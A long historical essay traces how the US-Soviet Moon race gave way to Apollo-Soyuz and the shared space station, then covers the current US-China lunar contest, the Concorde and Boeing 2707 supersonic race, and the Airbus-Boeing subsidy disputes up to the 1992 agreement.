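The Moon race was over more than twenty years before Americans and Russians agreed to build a space station together, so the station can't have ended it. The race grew out of missile programmes. After the Second World War, both countries based their early rockets on Nazi Germany's V-2, as NASA notes in its history of later joint flights. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human in April 1961. Six weeks later, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to fund an American Moon landing by the end of the decade. Both sides would need new rockets for a landing, which cancelled much of the Soviet lead.

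Kennedy wanted a Moon landing for prestige. In a taped meeting in November 1962, he told James Webb, who ran NASA, "I'm not that interested in space". He thought only beating the Soviets justified spending so much.

### Kennedy's offer

Kennedy also tried to turn the race into a joint project. He first raised the idea with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in June 1961. Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025). By 1963 Apollo, the American Moon programme, was costing more than expected, and critics questioned its scientific value. Scientific American's *The Forgotten JFK Proposal* connects these doubts to Kennedy's speech at the United Nations on September 20, 1963, in which he proposed "a joint expedition to the moon".

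Merriman Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, reported that Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called the speech "very good". But the Soviet government never accepted the offer. Some historians think Khrushchev saw it as a trick to open up Soviet society. Soviet space launchers were also closely related to Soviet missiles, so visiting engineers might have learned how few missiles there were. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said his father was coming round to the idea when Kennedy was killed that November, but no known Soviet document confirms this.

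Kennedy's proposal also angered some of his own supporters in Congress, according to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*. That December, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint Moon landing with any country without congressional consent. The project might have failed in Washington even if Khrushchev had accepted.

### How the race ended

NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4 percent in 1966. It was 2.3 percent in 1969, the year of the landing, and about 1 percent by 1975. The share fell partly because NASA had finished building its launch sites and test stands, but the Vietnam War and new social programmes were also competing for money. The United States was already winding down its effort before it won the race. In August 1968, about a year before the landing, NASA decided to build no more of the Saturn V rockets that carried astronauts to the Moon.

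Soviet leaders approved their own Moon landing programme only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech to Congress. Its rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage, and Soviet engineers never test-fired the complete stage on the ground. The N1 launched four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed each time. The second launch destroyed its pad on July 3, 1969, seventeen days before Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon.

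*China Plans "Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous" to Land Taikonauts on Moon* (Marcia Smith, 2026) dates the American victory to the Apollo 11 landing on July 20, 1969. Five more crews landed, the last in December 1972, and NASA cancelled three further landings. The Soviet government suspended work on its N1 Moon rocket in 1974 and cancelled it in 1976. It did not publicly admit until 1989 that it had been in the race.

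The landing best marks the end of the race, since no other country could be first after that. The ending resembles a market shift, because the winner soon lost interest too. The two countries kept competing in other kinds of spaceflight. The Soviets launched the first space station, Salyut 1, in 1971. In 1976 they approved a reusable shuttle, Buran, partly because they feared the American Space Shuttle would have military uses.

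### Apollo-Soyuz

In October 1970, American and Soviet engineers met in Moscow to discuss docking equipment that would let one country's spacecraft rescue the other's crew. The need for better safety became obvious in June 1971, when three cosmonauts returning in Soyuz 11 without pressure suits suffocated after their cabin lost its air. At talks in Moscow that winter, according to NASA's chronology, the Soviets committed to docking an American Apollo spacecraft with a Salyut station. They later replaced the Salyut with a Soyuz because the Salyut would have needed a second docking port.

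President Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the agreement in May 1972, at the summit that also produced the first limits on strategic missiles. Ezell and Ezell (1978), in *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the project, see an advantage in its fixed date, because the two sides had to fly together in 1975 and everyone would know if they didn't. The missile agreement had no such test.

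Earlier docking systems worked like a plug and socket, so two spacecraft with the same part couldn't connect. The new system put a similar ring on each craft, and either ring could capture the other. The Soviet version absorbed the shock of contact with gears and motors, while the American one used hydraulics. The engineers agreed on the surfaces that had to meet and left each country to build its own mechanism. The two craft also needed an airlock between them, because Apollo's cabin held almost pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, whereas Soyuz used ordinary air. An astronaut moving straight from Soyuz to Apollo would have risked the bends.

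This arrangement reduced what each side had to reveal, though the Soviets still had to reveal more than they were used to. NASA had already published most of what there was to know about Apollo, but Soviet officials had to explain why the Soyuz 11 crew had died and what they had changed since. *The Partnership* records that two 1974 articles in the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, based on conversations with NASA astronauts, described Soyuz as a marginal design, less capable in some respects than an American capsule of 13 years earlier. In April 1975 a Soyuz on its way to a Salyut station aborted its launch, and the Soviets told NASA that its rocket was an older type than the one for the joint flight. Later that month they let the American crew see the launch site at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan.

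The two craft docked on July 17, 1975, and stayed together for about two days. NASA spent roughly $250 million on the mission and used an Apollo spacecraft left over from the Moon programme. NASA had no more Apollos to fly, and its astronauts did not return to space until 1981.

In 1977 the two sides agreed to study a flight by the Shuttle to a Salyut. Relations were already worsening, and the Carter administration did little to pursue the idea. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan allowed the space agreement to expire in 1982. The project had taken money and years of work, but neither country's space programme depended on it, so cancelling the next stage was a way to show displeasure while losing little. Both governments had ostensibly seen joint flights as a way to increase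 understanding and reduce conflict, according to *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a 1985 account by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, but projects with that purpose are easy to give up when conflict is at its worst.

The docking system outlasted the agreement. Soviet engineers developed it further for the Buran, and the Space Shuttle later used this version to dock with a Russian station.

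### The bargain of 1992 and 1993

When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Russia had a working space station, Mir, but too little money to run it properly. The United States had been designing a station since 1984 and had put none of it in orbit. In June 1992 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed an agreement to cooperate in space "on the basis of equality, reciprocity and mutual benefit" (reprinted in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*). The agreement provided for American astronauts to visit Mir and Russian cosmonauts to fly on the Shuttle.

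The Clinton administration went much further. In September 1993 Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin agreed to combine the two countries' station plans. The United States would pay Russia $400 million over four years for services and let it launch more Western communications satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station*. In return, Russia formally promised not to sell missile technology to Third World countries for military uses. That summer, under American pressure, Russia had also dropped the part of a contract with India that covered the know-how to make rocket engines, though it would still supply the engines.

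In December 1993 the existing station partners (the United States, Japan, Canada and nine European countries) invited Russia to join. A protocol signed that month set out the preparatory stage, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. The Shuttle would make up to ten flights to Mir, and Americans would spend a total of 24 months aboard. An interim agreement in June 1994 gave Russia seats on the shared station's governing boards, and NASA signed the contract for the $400 million. Yuri Koptev, head of the Russian space agency, said he would have liked four times as much, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Space Deal Fails to Satisfy Russia*.

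NASA eventually planned to spend more than the contract's $400 million. The Office of Technology Assessment put NASA's purchases from Russia at nearly $650 million for fiscal years 1994 to 1997, by far the largest transfer of American public money to Russian organisations. The United States also paid about $200 million for the station's first module, Zarya, which the Moscow company Khrunichev built and Russia launched in November 1998.

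### Keeping the rocket engineers at home

*U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) describes the American motives for a joint station. As the Soviet Union broke up, American intelligence agencies warned that governments seeking nuclear weapons might hire Russian scientists, including specialists in missiles and rocket engines. Energia and Khrunichev, the companies with the most to gain from a joint station, also made military spacecraft and missile parts. Station work would keep their engineers employed in Russia and give the companies a reason to obey export rules. The White House also wanted to support Yeltsin's reforms and help Russia keep a symbol of its standing as a great power.

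NASA needed Russia's involvement for political support at home almost as much as Russian industry needed NASA's money. In June 1993 the American station survived a vote to cancel it in the House of Representatives by 216 to 215. A year later, with Russia in the programme, it survived by more than a hundred votes.

To judge the results, Logsdon and Millar brought together ten specialists on Russia and security in December 2000. One participant said that Western business had kept missile specialists from emigrating and that companies such as Khrunichev had moved most of their production from weapons to civilian goods. But Russian firms had also made deals with Iraq, Iran and India in the 1990s, and the same participant described a continuing struggle between the two kinds of customer. Private contracts with American aerospace companies brought in much more hard currency than the station did,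 and nobody can know how many engineers would have gone abroad without this money. NASA paid for the study but let the editors reach their own conclusions.

The missile promise also became harder to enforce as the partnership grew. In 2000 Congress prohibited most payments to Russia for the station unless the president certified that Russia was not helping Iran with missiles or weapons of mass destruction. Five years later Congress made an exception because NASA needed seats on Russian spacecraft.

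### From Mir to the International Space Station

Between 1995 and 1998 the Shuttle docked with Mir nine times, and seven American astronauts lived aboard. They learned about running an old station and about long stays in space, which the Russians had practised for years. In 1997 a fire filled Mir with smoke, and four months later a cargo ship hit and punctured one of its modules. Some members of Congress wanted to bring the Americans home. NASA sent another astronaut anyway, partly because abandoning Mir would have endangered the larger project.

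The Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1995 about relying on Russia for parts on the "critical path", the parts the station could not go ahead without. Earlier joint projects had kept Russian contributions off this path, but in the new design the Russian service module, Zvezda, would provide the first living quarters and the engines that kept the station in orbit. The warning proved correct when the Russian government paid its contractors late and Zvezda arrived in July 2000, about two years behind schedule. NASA had meanwhile sent Russia more money and begun building a substitute module. The first crew, one American and two Russians, moved in that November.

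The Russian and American halves of the finished station still work badly without each other. Even at 400 kilometres up, air slows the station enough that it loses height and needs regular pushes. These have come mainly from the Russian module Zvezda and docked Russian cargo ships. Large American gyroscopes hold the station at the right angle without using fuel, but when they reach their limit, thrusters have to take over, and the main ones are Russian. American solar panels supply most of the electricity, including some of what the Russian half uses.

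The two countries have also depended on each other for transport. After the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew, Russian Soyuz craft were the only way to change the station's crews for more than two years. The same was true from the Shuttle's retirement in 2011 until SpaceX, an American company, flew its first astronauts in 2020. NASA bought about 70 Soyuz seats between 2006 and 2020 for about $4 billion. That is six times what it spent in Russia in the programme's first four years, before adjusting for inflation, and by then NASA was paying for transport rather than providing aid.

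### Two wars in Ukraine

This dependence was first seriously tested in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for space, was under American sanctions and suggested that Americans reach the station by trampoline. He also said Russia would leave after 2020, but within a year its space agency had agreed to stay until 2024.

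Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 further strained the partnership. Rogozin, by then head of the space agency Roscosmos, asked who would keep the station from falling on the United States or Europe if sanctions ended the cooperation. President Vladimir Putin replaced him in July. On the same day, the two agencies agreed to exchange seats without payment, so that an American would fly on each Soyuz and a Russian on each regular SpaceX flight. If either craft stopped flying, the station would still have someone aboard who knew how to run each half. According to ABC News' *NASA chief visits Russia's space launchpad for U.S.-Russian crew launch* (2026), each country's crews were still flying on the other's craft in July 2026.

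In 2022 the European Space Agency ended its partnership with Russia on a Mars mission, although the rover was almost ready and needed a Russian rocket and landing platform. The rover could be stored until a new rocket was available. The space station couldn't be put on hold that way because people were aboard, and if the United States and Russia had tried to separate their halves, both would probably have lost the station.

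Dependence only partly explains why the cooperation lasted. By 2022 NASA could reach the station without Soyuz, and American cargo ships have since raised its orbit. Russia had announced that it would leave after 2024, but in 2023 it extended its stay to 2028. Both governments still valued the station, and Russia had nowhere else to send its cosmonauts. *Soviet/Russian-American space cooperation*, a 1997 dissertation, asked whether the cooperation could outlast the conditions that had produced it. It has, but it has not spread beyond the station. Plans for Russia to join Artemis, NASA's new Moon programme, failed, and Roscosmos began working with China instead.

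### Prestige, cost and the Soviet collapse

Prestige explains why the race began and why it stopped so suddenly. Cost helps explain why Kennedy looked for a partner and why American spending fell before the landing. But cost alone did not produce cooperation, since Apollo was already very expensive in 1963 and Kennedy's offer of a partnership still failed.

The Soviet collapse was the main cause of the shared station, though it came too late to have ended the Moon race. The collapse weakened military objections on both sides, left Russia's space industry looking for customers, and made Russia a much cheaper partner.

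The station was still a synthesis, because Russia had a station in orbit, years of experience with long flights and a reliable way of getting crews up and down, all of which the United States lacked. Leon Fuerth, Gore's national security adviser and one of the people behind the invitation, called it a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble". The two countries would have had little to combine if the collapse had gone further and Russia had lost its space industry. Without the collapse, they might have managed another brief docking, but probably not a station that neither could run alone.

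### The station's last years

In July 2026 Roscosmos announced that Russia and the United States would operate the station through 2030, two years longer than Roscosmos had agreed to the previous summer. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reports that there is a joint programme to wind down flights in late 2030, and that air leaks on the ageing station have strained relations. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had come to Baikonur to watch a Soyuz launch, the first visit by a NASA chief in eight years. Isaacman said the talks on the extension also covered technical standards that both countries could use on their future stations.

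That date may change. In October Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, told the upper house of parliament that the partners were discussing an extension to 2032, according to Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026). Russia still plans to start assembling its own station in 2028.

NASA wants to rent space on private stations. It asked companies for proposals on October 9, according to Houston Public Media's *NASA is decommissioning the ISS* (2026). If these plans go ahead, Americans and Russians will again have separate stations. They may have compatible docking ports, much as they did in 1975, but neither would need the other's engines or electricity.

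### China and the new Moon contest

China has never been a partner in the station. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause that Congress attaches to NASA's funding, has barred the agency from working directly with China without special clearance. China had planned its own station since 1992, so the law didn't cause it to build one, but the law did close off the alternative of joining the shared station. China had completed its own by the end of 2022.

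American policy has been moving towards wider restrictions. A proposed rule would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment to scientists funded by any federal agency, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which cites the *Washington Post*. The proposal drew nearly half a million public comments, and about 88 percent of the 50,000 that the *Post* analysed were negative. A temporary funding law delayed the rule from October to December 2026. The restrictions also have supporters. The Washington Examiner's editorial *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) calls for strict enforcement of the existing law.

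Meanwhile both countries are trying to land people on the Moon. Marcia Smith sets out their plans as of November 2026:

| Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Four astronauts flew around the Moon in April | Launch-abort test of the new crew capsule in February |
| 2027 | Crewed test in Earth orbit of docking with two landers | Uncrewed flight of the capsule in Earth orbit |
| 2028 | Crewed landings | Uncrewed test landing |
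| 2029 | | Uncrewed rehearsal of the whole mission |
| 2030 | | Crewed landing |

China has promised since 2023 to land before 2030, which would leave almost no time after the rehearsal. In early December, Beijing was preparing to test its new rocket, according to Newman's *La course à la Lune avec les États-Unis s'intensifie* (2026). The American dates are no more certain. The original goal was 2024, and the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers have yet to carry anyone. NASA will not choose between them until tests show which is clearly better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

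Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, finds that both sides are moving more slowly than their language suggests. China called off the August launch of Chang'e-7, a robotic mission to the lunar south pole, hours before lift-off and postponed it to 2027 or later. NASA had hoped private companies would make up to four robotic landings in 2026, but none of the landers had launched by late October. Isaacman acknowledged that the contest helps NASA: "The latitude to execute on our strategy is based on China." NASA therefore has little reason to describe China as slow.

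The current race may not end with a first landing, as the race of the 1960s did. Both countries want bases near the south pole, where there may be ice to mine, and good sites are scarce. Isaacman said that Chang'e-7 could have denied the United States access to some of the most interesting sites. One robotic lander seems unlikely to do that, especially as a 1967 treaty forbids countries to claim territory on the Moon. But a crewed base would occupy its site for years, and whoever arrived second would have to build somewhere else or ask to share.

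## The supersonic airliner race

In June 1963, two years after asking Congress to fund a Moon landing, President Kennedy announced that the United States would build an airliner that could fly faster than sound. Britain and France had signed a treaty the previous November to build one together, the Concorde, and the Soviet Union was working on the Tupolev Tu-144. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) notes that Kennedy spoke the day after the American airline Pan Am ordered Concordes.

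Governments expected airlines to buy faster aircraft because airlines always had. Four-engined propeller airliners replaced the twin-engined DC-3 after the Second World War, and jets replaced the propeller airliners around 1960, long before the older aircraft had worn out. Air forces already flew supersonic aircraft, and civil designs had usually followed military ones.

In 1959 a committee of aircraft makers, airlines and officials warned that unless Britain started soon, it would "never regain a competitive position" in long-range supersonic aircraft. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) reprints the warning along with Cabinet papers and the recollections of people who worked on the project. Britain first looked for an American partner, but the British wanted an aluminium aircraft that flew at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, while the Americans preferred a steel one that flew at about Mach 3.

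When the British Cabinet considered a partnership with France in November 1962, the deputy prime minister, R. A. Butler, reported that staying out could mean "contracting out of the large passenger aircraft business". He also warned that American industry might later produce something better. Neither the manufacturers nor the state airline BOAC would risk their own money. A Cabinet official recalled that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan settled the matter by saying, "I am not going to allow De Gaulle to do it alone". The treaty joined two countries that might have competed with each other so that they could compete with the United States.

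The United States tried to win with a better aircraft instead of an earlier one. The Boeing 2707 was to carry nearly 300 passengers, roughly three times as many as Concorde, at about 1,800 miles an hour. At that speed friction with the air would overheat aluminium, so Boeing had to use titanium, which was expensive and hard to work. Boeing won the government's design competition in 1966 with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but switched to fixed wings two years later. The government had agreed to pay 90 percent of the development costs.

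### The boom, the fuel and the seats

An aircraft creates pressure waves that spread through the air at the speed of sound. A supersonic aircraft outruns these waves, which merge into a cone-shaped shock wave behind it. People on the ground hear a boom when the edge of the cone passes over them. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic and is heard across a strip of land tens of miles wide.

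In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how many sonic booms people would accept. Military aircraft produced 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). Novak (2026) writes in *FAA Takes First Step to Scrap the Ban on Supersonic Flights* that military flights in the 1960s broke windows and dishes. If supersonic airliners had to slow down over land, they would save time mainly on ocean routes, and airlines would need far fewer of them.

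Shock waves also take energy to make, so supersonic flight uses a lot of fuel. Half of Concorde's 400,000-pound take-off weight was fuel, and only 6 percent was passengers and cargo. Concorde's main competitor for airlines' money was the Boeing 747, a slower jet with about 400 seats that entered service in 1970. The table uses Bell's figures for full aircraft, and the last row multiplies them by the 3,450 miles that the 1959 committee allowed for a non-stop Atlantic crossing.

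| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 112 | 400 |
| Fuel per hour | 75,000 lb | 22,400 lb |
| Fuel per passenger per hour | 670 lb | 56 lb |
| Fuel per passenger per mile | 0.58 lb | 0.09 lb |
| Fuel per passenger across the Atlantic | 2,000 lb | 310 lb |

The figure of 2,000 pounds of fuel per passenger for Concorde is somewhat too high, because 112 passengers at that rate would need more fuel than the aircraft could hold. A full tank held about 1,800 pounds per passenger, and some of that had to be left in reserve at landing. The gap is still around five to one.

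Supporters of supersonic flight had hoped that speed would make up for the small cabin, since a faster aircraft can make more trips, but it did so only partly. Bell's figures imply average speeds of about 1,150 miles an hour for Concorde and 620 for the 747. In an hour, Concorde could provide about 129,000 passenger-miles of travel and the 747 about 249,000. The larger Boeing 2707 would have done much better on this measure but still used a lot of fuel. By one 1971 estimate, 500 American supersonic airliners would need as much oil as Alaska's entire North Slope produced.

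### How Congress stopped the Boeing 2707

For most of the 1960s, opponents of the American airliner lost easily. In 1963 Representative Roman Pucinski, whose Chicago district lay beside O'Hare airport, tried to delete almost all of its $60 million budget and lost 125 to 70. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin lost a similar vote 58 to 22 in December 1969. But a year later the Senate voted 52 to 41 to delete all $290 million President Richard Nixon had requested.

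By then, Boeing was ready to build two prototypes, which more than tripled the project's annual cost while the Vietnam War was straining the federal budget. The first Earth Day, in April 1970, had shown members of Congress how many voters cared about pollution, and there were now elections that autumn. The House still supported the airliner. After opponents in the Senate held up the Transportation Department's whole budget, the two chambers agreed to fund the project until the end of March 1971 and then vote again.

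Supporters said the government would recover its money once Boeing had sold 300 aircraft. They added that stopping would waste the more than $800 million already spent. The economist Paul Samuelson replied that this argument would be even stronger after another billion had been spent, and advised Congress to cut its losses. Advertisements by unions and manufacturers promised 150,000 jobs, but another economist, Wassily Leontief, expected fewer than 3,000 new jobs in the near future.

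The dispute about the atmosphere was harder to settle. The airliners would cruise in the stratosphere, where the air mixes so little that exhaust can remain for years. Opponents feared that water vapour from the engines would destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light, and so cause more skin cancer. William Kellogg of the National Center for Atmospheric Research testified for the airliner. He compared the likely ozone loss, about 2 percent, to the difference between living in Washington and living a mile higher in Boulder. He also suggested describing 10,000 extra cancers a year as one for every 20,000 people.

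Supporters replied that two prototypes could not damage the atmosphere and would help answer the scientific questions. Bell doubts that a test programme of 100 flying hours could have helped. The argument also weakened their case on cost, because the government could recover its money only if Boeing went on to build hundreds of aircraft.

Their other main argument was that somebody would build supersonic airliners anyway. The unions' advertisement showed a Tu-144 and called it "the best that rubles could buy". Treasury Secretary John Connally said an American airliner would improve the trade balance by up to $22 billion over 20 years. The programme's director, William Magruder, warned that the American share of the jet airliner market outside the communist countries would fall by 15 percentage points if Europe succeeded with Concorde and its new subsonic jets. Opponents pointed out that this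 would leave the United States with 69 percent. Some supporters argued that foreign makers would care less about pollution, so the United States should build a cleaner aircraft.

On March 18, 1971, the House voted 217 to 204 to delete the airliner's funding, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971). Under a new rule, the House recorded how each member voted on such amendments, so members could not secretly vote for the airliner while claiming to oppose it. Nixon then lobbied senators in person. Time's *How the SST Died* describes a friendly letter telling Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine that a naval shipyard on the state's border would stay open. She showed it to reporters. On March 24 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the funding, according to the League's *SST* (1971).

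The House tried to revive the project in May by redirecting $85 million from shutting it down to development. The Senate blocked this on May 19 by 58 to 37, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54* (1971). By then the government had spent nearly $1 billion, and no American supersonic airliner had flown.

In 1974 Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress to find out why the airliner had been defeated. Its consistent supporters mostly blamed environmentalists. But members who had switched to opposing it more often cited its cost or the need to improve other transport first, and many still liked the idea. Bell concludes that neither the environmental argument nor the economic one could have defeated the airliner alone. The replies came three years after the defeat, and politicians may have preferred to remember weighing budgets rather than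 responding to pressure from voters.

But public opposition needed to change only a few votes. Seven members changing sides in the House, or three in the Senate, would have reversed the result. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, a former supporter, explained that his mail had been heavily against the aircraft.

### Why Concorde continued

Britain had tried to leave the race much earlier. In October 1964 a new Labour government, short of money, announced that it wanted to re-examine Concorde, which ministers meant to cancel. They then found that the treaty the previous government had signed did not explain how to withdraw. Its seven short articles, reprinted in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty* (1962), cover sharing the work, the costs and the proceeds. A minister confirmed in Parliament that there was no break clause (Hansard, 1973). Peter Thorneycroft, who had led the early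 negotiations, once said that nobody could begin something so large with the French by assuming that it would stop.

The British government's lawyers advised that France could sue at the International Court of Justice and might win about £200 million, more than the original estimate for developing the aircraft. Eileen Denza, who researched the figure for the Foreign Office, recalled that Britain would have paid half the bill while France took all the credit. Johnman and Lynch report in *A Treaty too Far* (2002) that cancelling therefore seemed likely to cost more than continuing. The government dropped its plan to cancel in January 1965.

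The threat may have been weaker than it looked. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister at the time, later heard from senior sources that France had been about to give in. Another official believed that France's lawyers had expected to lose. Britain also wanted good relations with France because it hoped to join the European Community, and the yearly cost of Concorde was never quite high enough to force a decision. The missing clause mattered partly because ministers had other reasons not to test it.

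By 1967, 16 airlines had reserved 74 Concordes. Sir George Edwards, who ran the British manufacturer, called these "phoney orders", because the airlines had committed to very little and were mostly protecting themselves against one another. Concorde's prospects worsened after Congress's decision in 1971, even though that decision removed its American competitor. Airlines probably had less reason to buy a fast, expensive aircraft once they no longer feared that others would have a faster one. Pan Am and TWA dropped their reservations in January 1973, and the other foreign airlines followed.

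In July 1974 Britain and France agreed to complete only 16 aircraft. British Airways and Air France received 14 of them, in effect free of charge. The programme's cost had risen from an estimated £170 million to more than £1,700 million, partly because of inflation and devaluation.

Concorde entered service in 1976, but the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and New York's airport authority kept the aircraft out until the airlines won in court in 1977. Most other planned routes failed. Concorde could make an operating profit across the Atlantic because its purchase costs had been written off and its fares were high. A crash near Paris in July 2000 grounded the fleet for more than a year, and the airlines retired it in 2003.

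The Tu-144 flew first, on the last day of 1968, two months before Concorde. One crashed at the Paris air show in 1973. The Soviet airline Aeroflot carried passengers on the Tu-144 only from November 1977 to June 1978, between Moscow and Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan. The service ended shortly after another Tu-144 crashed on a test flight.

### What the United States lost by stopping

The United States lost the money it had spent and some skilled jobs, though Boeing had only about 4,800 people in Seattle working on the airliner in late 1970. It lost few sales, because the market that supporters had described hardly existed. Only British Airways and Air France bought Concordes. A bigger American aircraft might have sold better, but the sharp rise in oil prices after 1973 would have hurt it badly. Europe's lasting challenge to Boeing came from Airbus, which built subsonic jets.

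The United States withdrew because Congress lost the will to continue. The race as a whole ended because the market shifted. Airlines had found that more people would pay for a cheap seat than for a fast one, so even the countries that stayed in gained very little.

### Supersonic plans in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to end the ban on supersonic flight over land. On June 30, 2026, the agency proposed a replacement rule that would limit an aircraft's noise instead of its speed, and it hopes to make the rule final by mid-2027. NASA is testing the X-59, a research aircraft whose shape should make its sonic boom quieter. The X-59 had reached Mach 0.95 by early June 2026, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026).

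Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would fly at Mach 1.7 with 60 to 80 passengers, fewer than Concorde. InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026) counts 130 orders and preliminary orders from United, American and Japan Airlines. Concorde's 74 reservations are a reason to treat that number cautiously. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and other big engine makers declined to join, so Boom is developing its own engine. It ran the engine's core for the first time in November 2026 (Kardoudi, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*, 2026). Boom plans to sell the same core first in turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres, partly to raise money for the airliner.

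A quieter sonic boom would open routes over land, but it wouldn't reduce the fuel each passenger needs. Boom Supersonic had a 2029 target for its Overture airliner, but United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October that it would take longer, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

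## Airbus, Boeing and a subsidy dispute that keeps returning

In December 1970, while Britain and France were still developing Concorde, French and West German companies began Airbus, a joint venture to build ordinary subsonic jets. Airbus found the customers that Concorde never did. A Spanish partner joined in 1971 and a British one in 1979. By 1993 Airbus was earning $6.6 billion a year from commercial aircraft, compared with $20.6 billion at Boeing and $4.8 billion at McDonnell Douglas, according to GAO's *International Trade* (1994), a study by Congress's audit office.

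The United States and European governments have argued about subsidies to Airbus and Boeing since the late 1970s. They reached agreements in 1979, 1992 and 2021, but each time they left enough unsettled for the argument to resume.

### Launch aid and research money

A planemaker may have to sell as many as 600 aircraft of a new type to recover its costs. European governments have helped Airbus with launch aid, a loan towards developing a particular aircraft. Airbus repays it through a royalty on each aircraft it delivers. If the aircraft sells badly, Airbus pays fewer royalties and the government loses money. A commercial lender would charge a lot for taking that risk.

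In 1990 Gellman Research Associates, working for the US Commerce Department, estimated that European governments had committed a net $13.1 billion to Airbus, or $25.8 billion including the opportunity cost of the money. Airbus called the larger figure "a gross exaggeration" and said it was repaying the loans. Airbus had repaid less than $500 million when the study appeared, and had repaid about $3.5 billion by August 1993.

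Government support for Boeing has mostly been indirect. NASA and the Pentagon pay for aeronautical research, some of which later makes airliners cheaper to develop, and tax breaks let the company keep more of its profit. The law firm Arnold & Porter, working for the European side, estimated in 1991 that American planemakers had received $18 billion to $22 billion in indirect support between 1976 and 1990. The US government replied that the study greatly exaggerated how much military and space research helped airliners, and ignored similar benefits to Airbus.

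The United States and Europe had each paid for an estimate of the other's subsidies. The U.S. International Trade Commission reviewed both estimates in 1993. It found the launch aid figures broadly accurate, but concluded that nobody could measure indirect support until the two sides agreed on what to count. They still hadn't agreed when their next settlement broke down.

### The agreement of 1979

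When Airbus began selling aircraft in the United States in the late 1970s, the US government considered a countervailing duty, an import duty equal to the subsidy Airbus received. US airlines helped block it because Airbus was offering them good deals. Boeing and McDonnell Douglas instead asked for an international agreement that would open markets and limit subsidies.

The 1979 Agreement on Trade in Civil Aircraft removed tariffs and quotas, but its terms on subsidies were weak. The text, reprinted in the European Commission's *GATT Agreement on Trade in Civil Aircraft of 12 April 1979* (2021), commits governments to "seek to avoid adverse effects" on trade while taking into account how common government support is in the industry. It also says prices should reflect a "reasonable expectation" of recovering all costs. A government optimistic about sales could easily claim to meet that test,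 and the agreement set no limit on the amount of aid.

In 1984 Airbus launched the A320, a 150-seat jet that competed directly with Boeing's 737. The US government repeatedly considered trade action, but American planemakers repeatedly opposed it because they sold many aircraft in Europe and feared retaliation. American chipmakers were more willing to complain about Japan in 1985, when they had only a small share of the Japanese market to lose.

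In 1989, Washington challenged a German scheme to protect Airbus exports from exchange-rate losses. The German government had sold Germany's partner in Airbus to Daimler-Benz and promised to cover losses on exports if exchange rates moved against the company. A GATT panel ruled for the United States in January 1992. The European Commission refused to accept the ruling, but Germany had already ended the scheme on January 1. Washington had meanwhile filed a much broader complaint about Airbus subsidies, but suspended it in return for new talks.

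### The percentages of 1992

The United States and the European Community signed a second agreement on July 17, 1992. It banned new subsidies for producing large airliners and capped support for developing them at 33 percent of the cost. Gellman estimated that governments had previously paid about 75 percent of Airbus's development costs.

The 1992 agreement, *Application of the GATT Agreement on Trade in Civil Aircraft*, divides the 33 percent into two loans. A government could lend up to 25 percent of an aircraft's development cost at its own borrowing rate, and another 8 percent at one percentage point above that rate. Airbus had to be able to repay both loans within 17 years, based on a cautious sales forecast. For an aircraft that cost $12 billion to develop, governments could lend $3 billion at the lower rate and $960 million at the higher one.

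The agreement limited how much governments could lend but left them with most of the risk, because repayment could come late. Royalties had to repay 20 percent of the total by the time the company had delivered 40 percent of the aircraft it had forecast, and 70 percent by the time it had delivered 85 percent. If Airbus forecast 500 sales and made only 200, a government that followed this schedule would recover a fifth of what it was owed.

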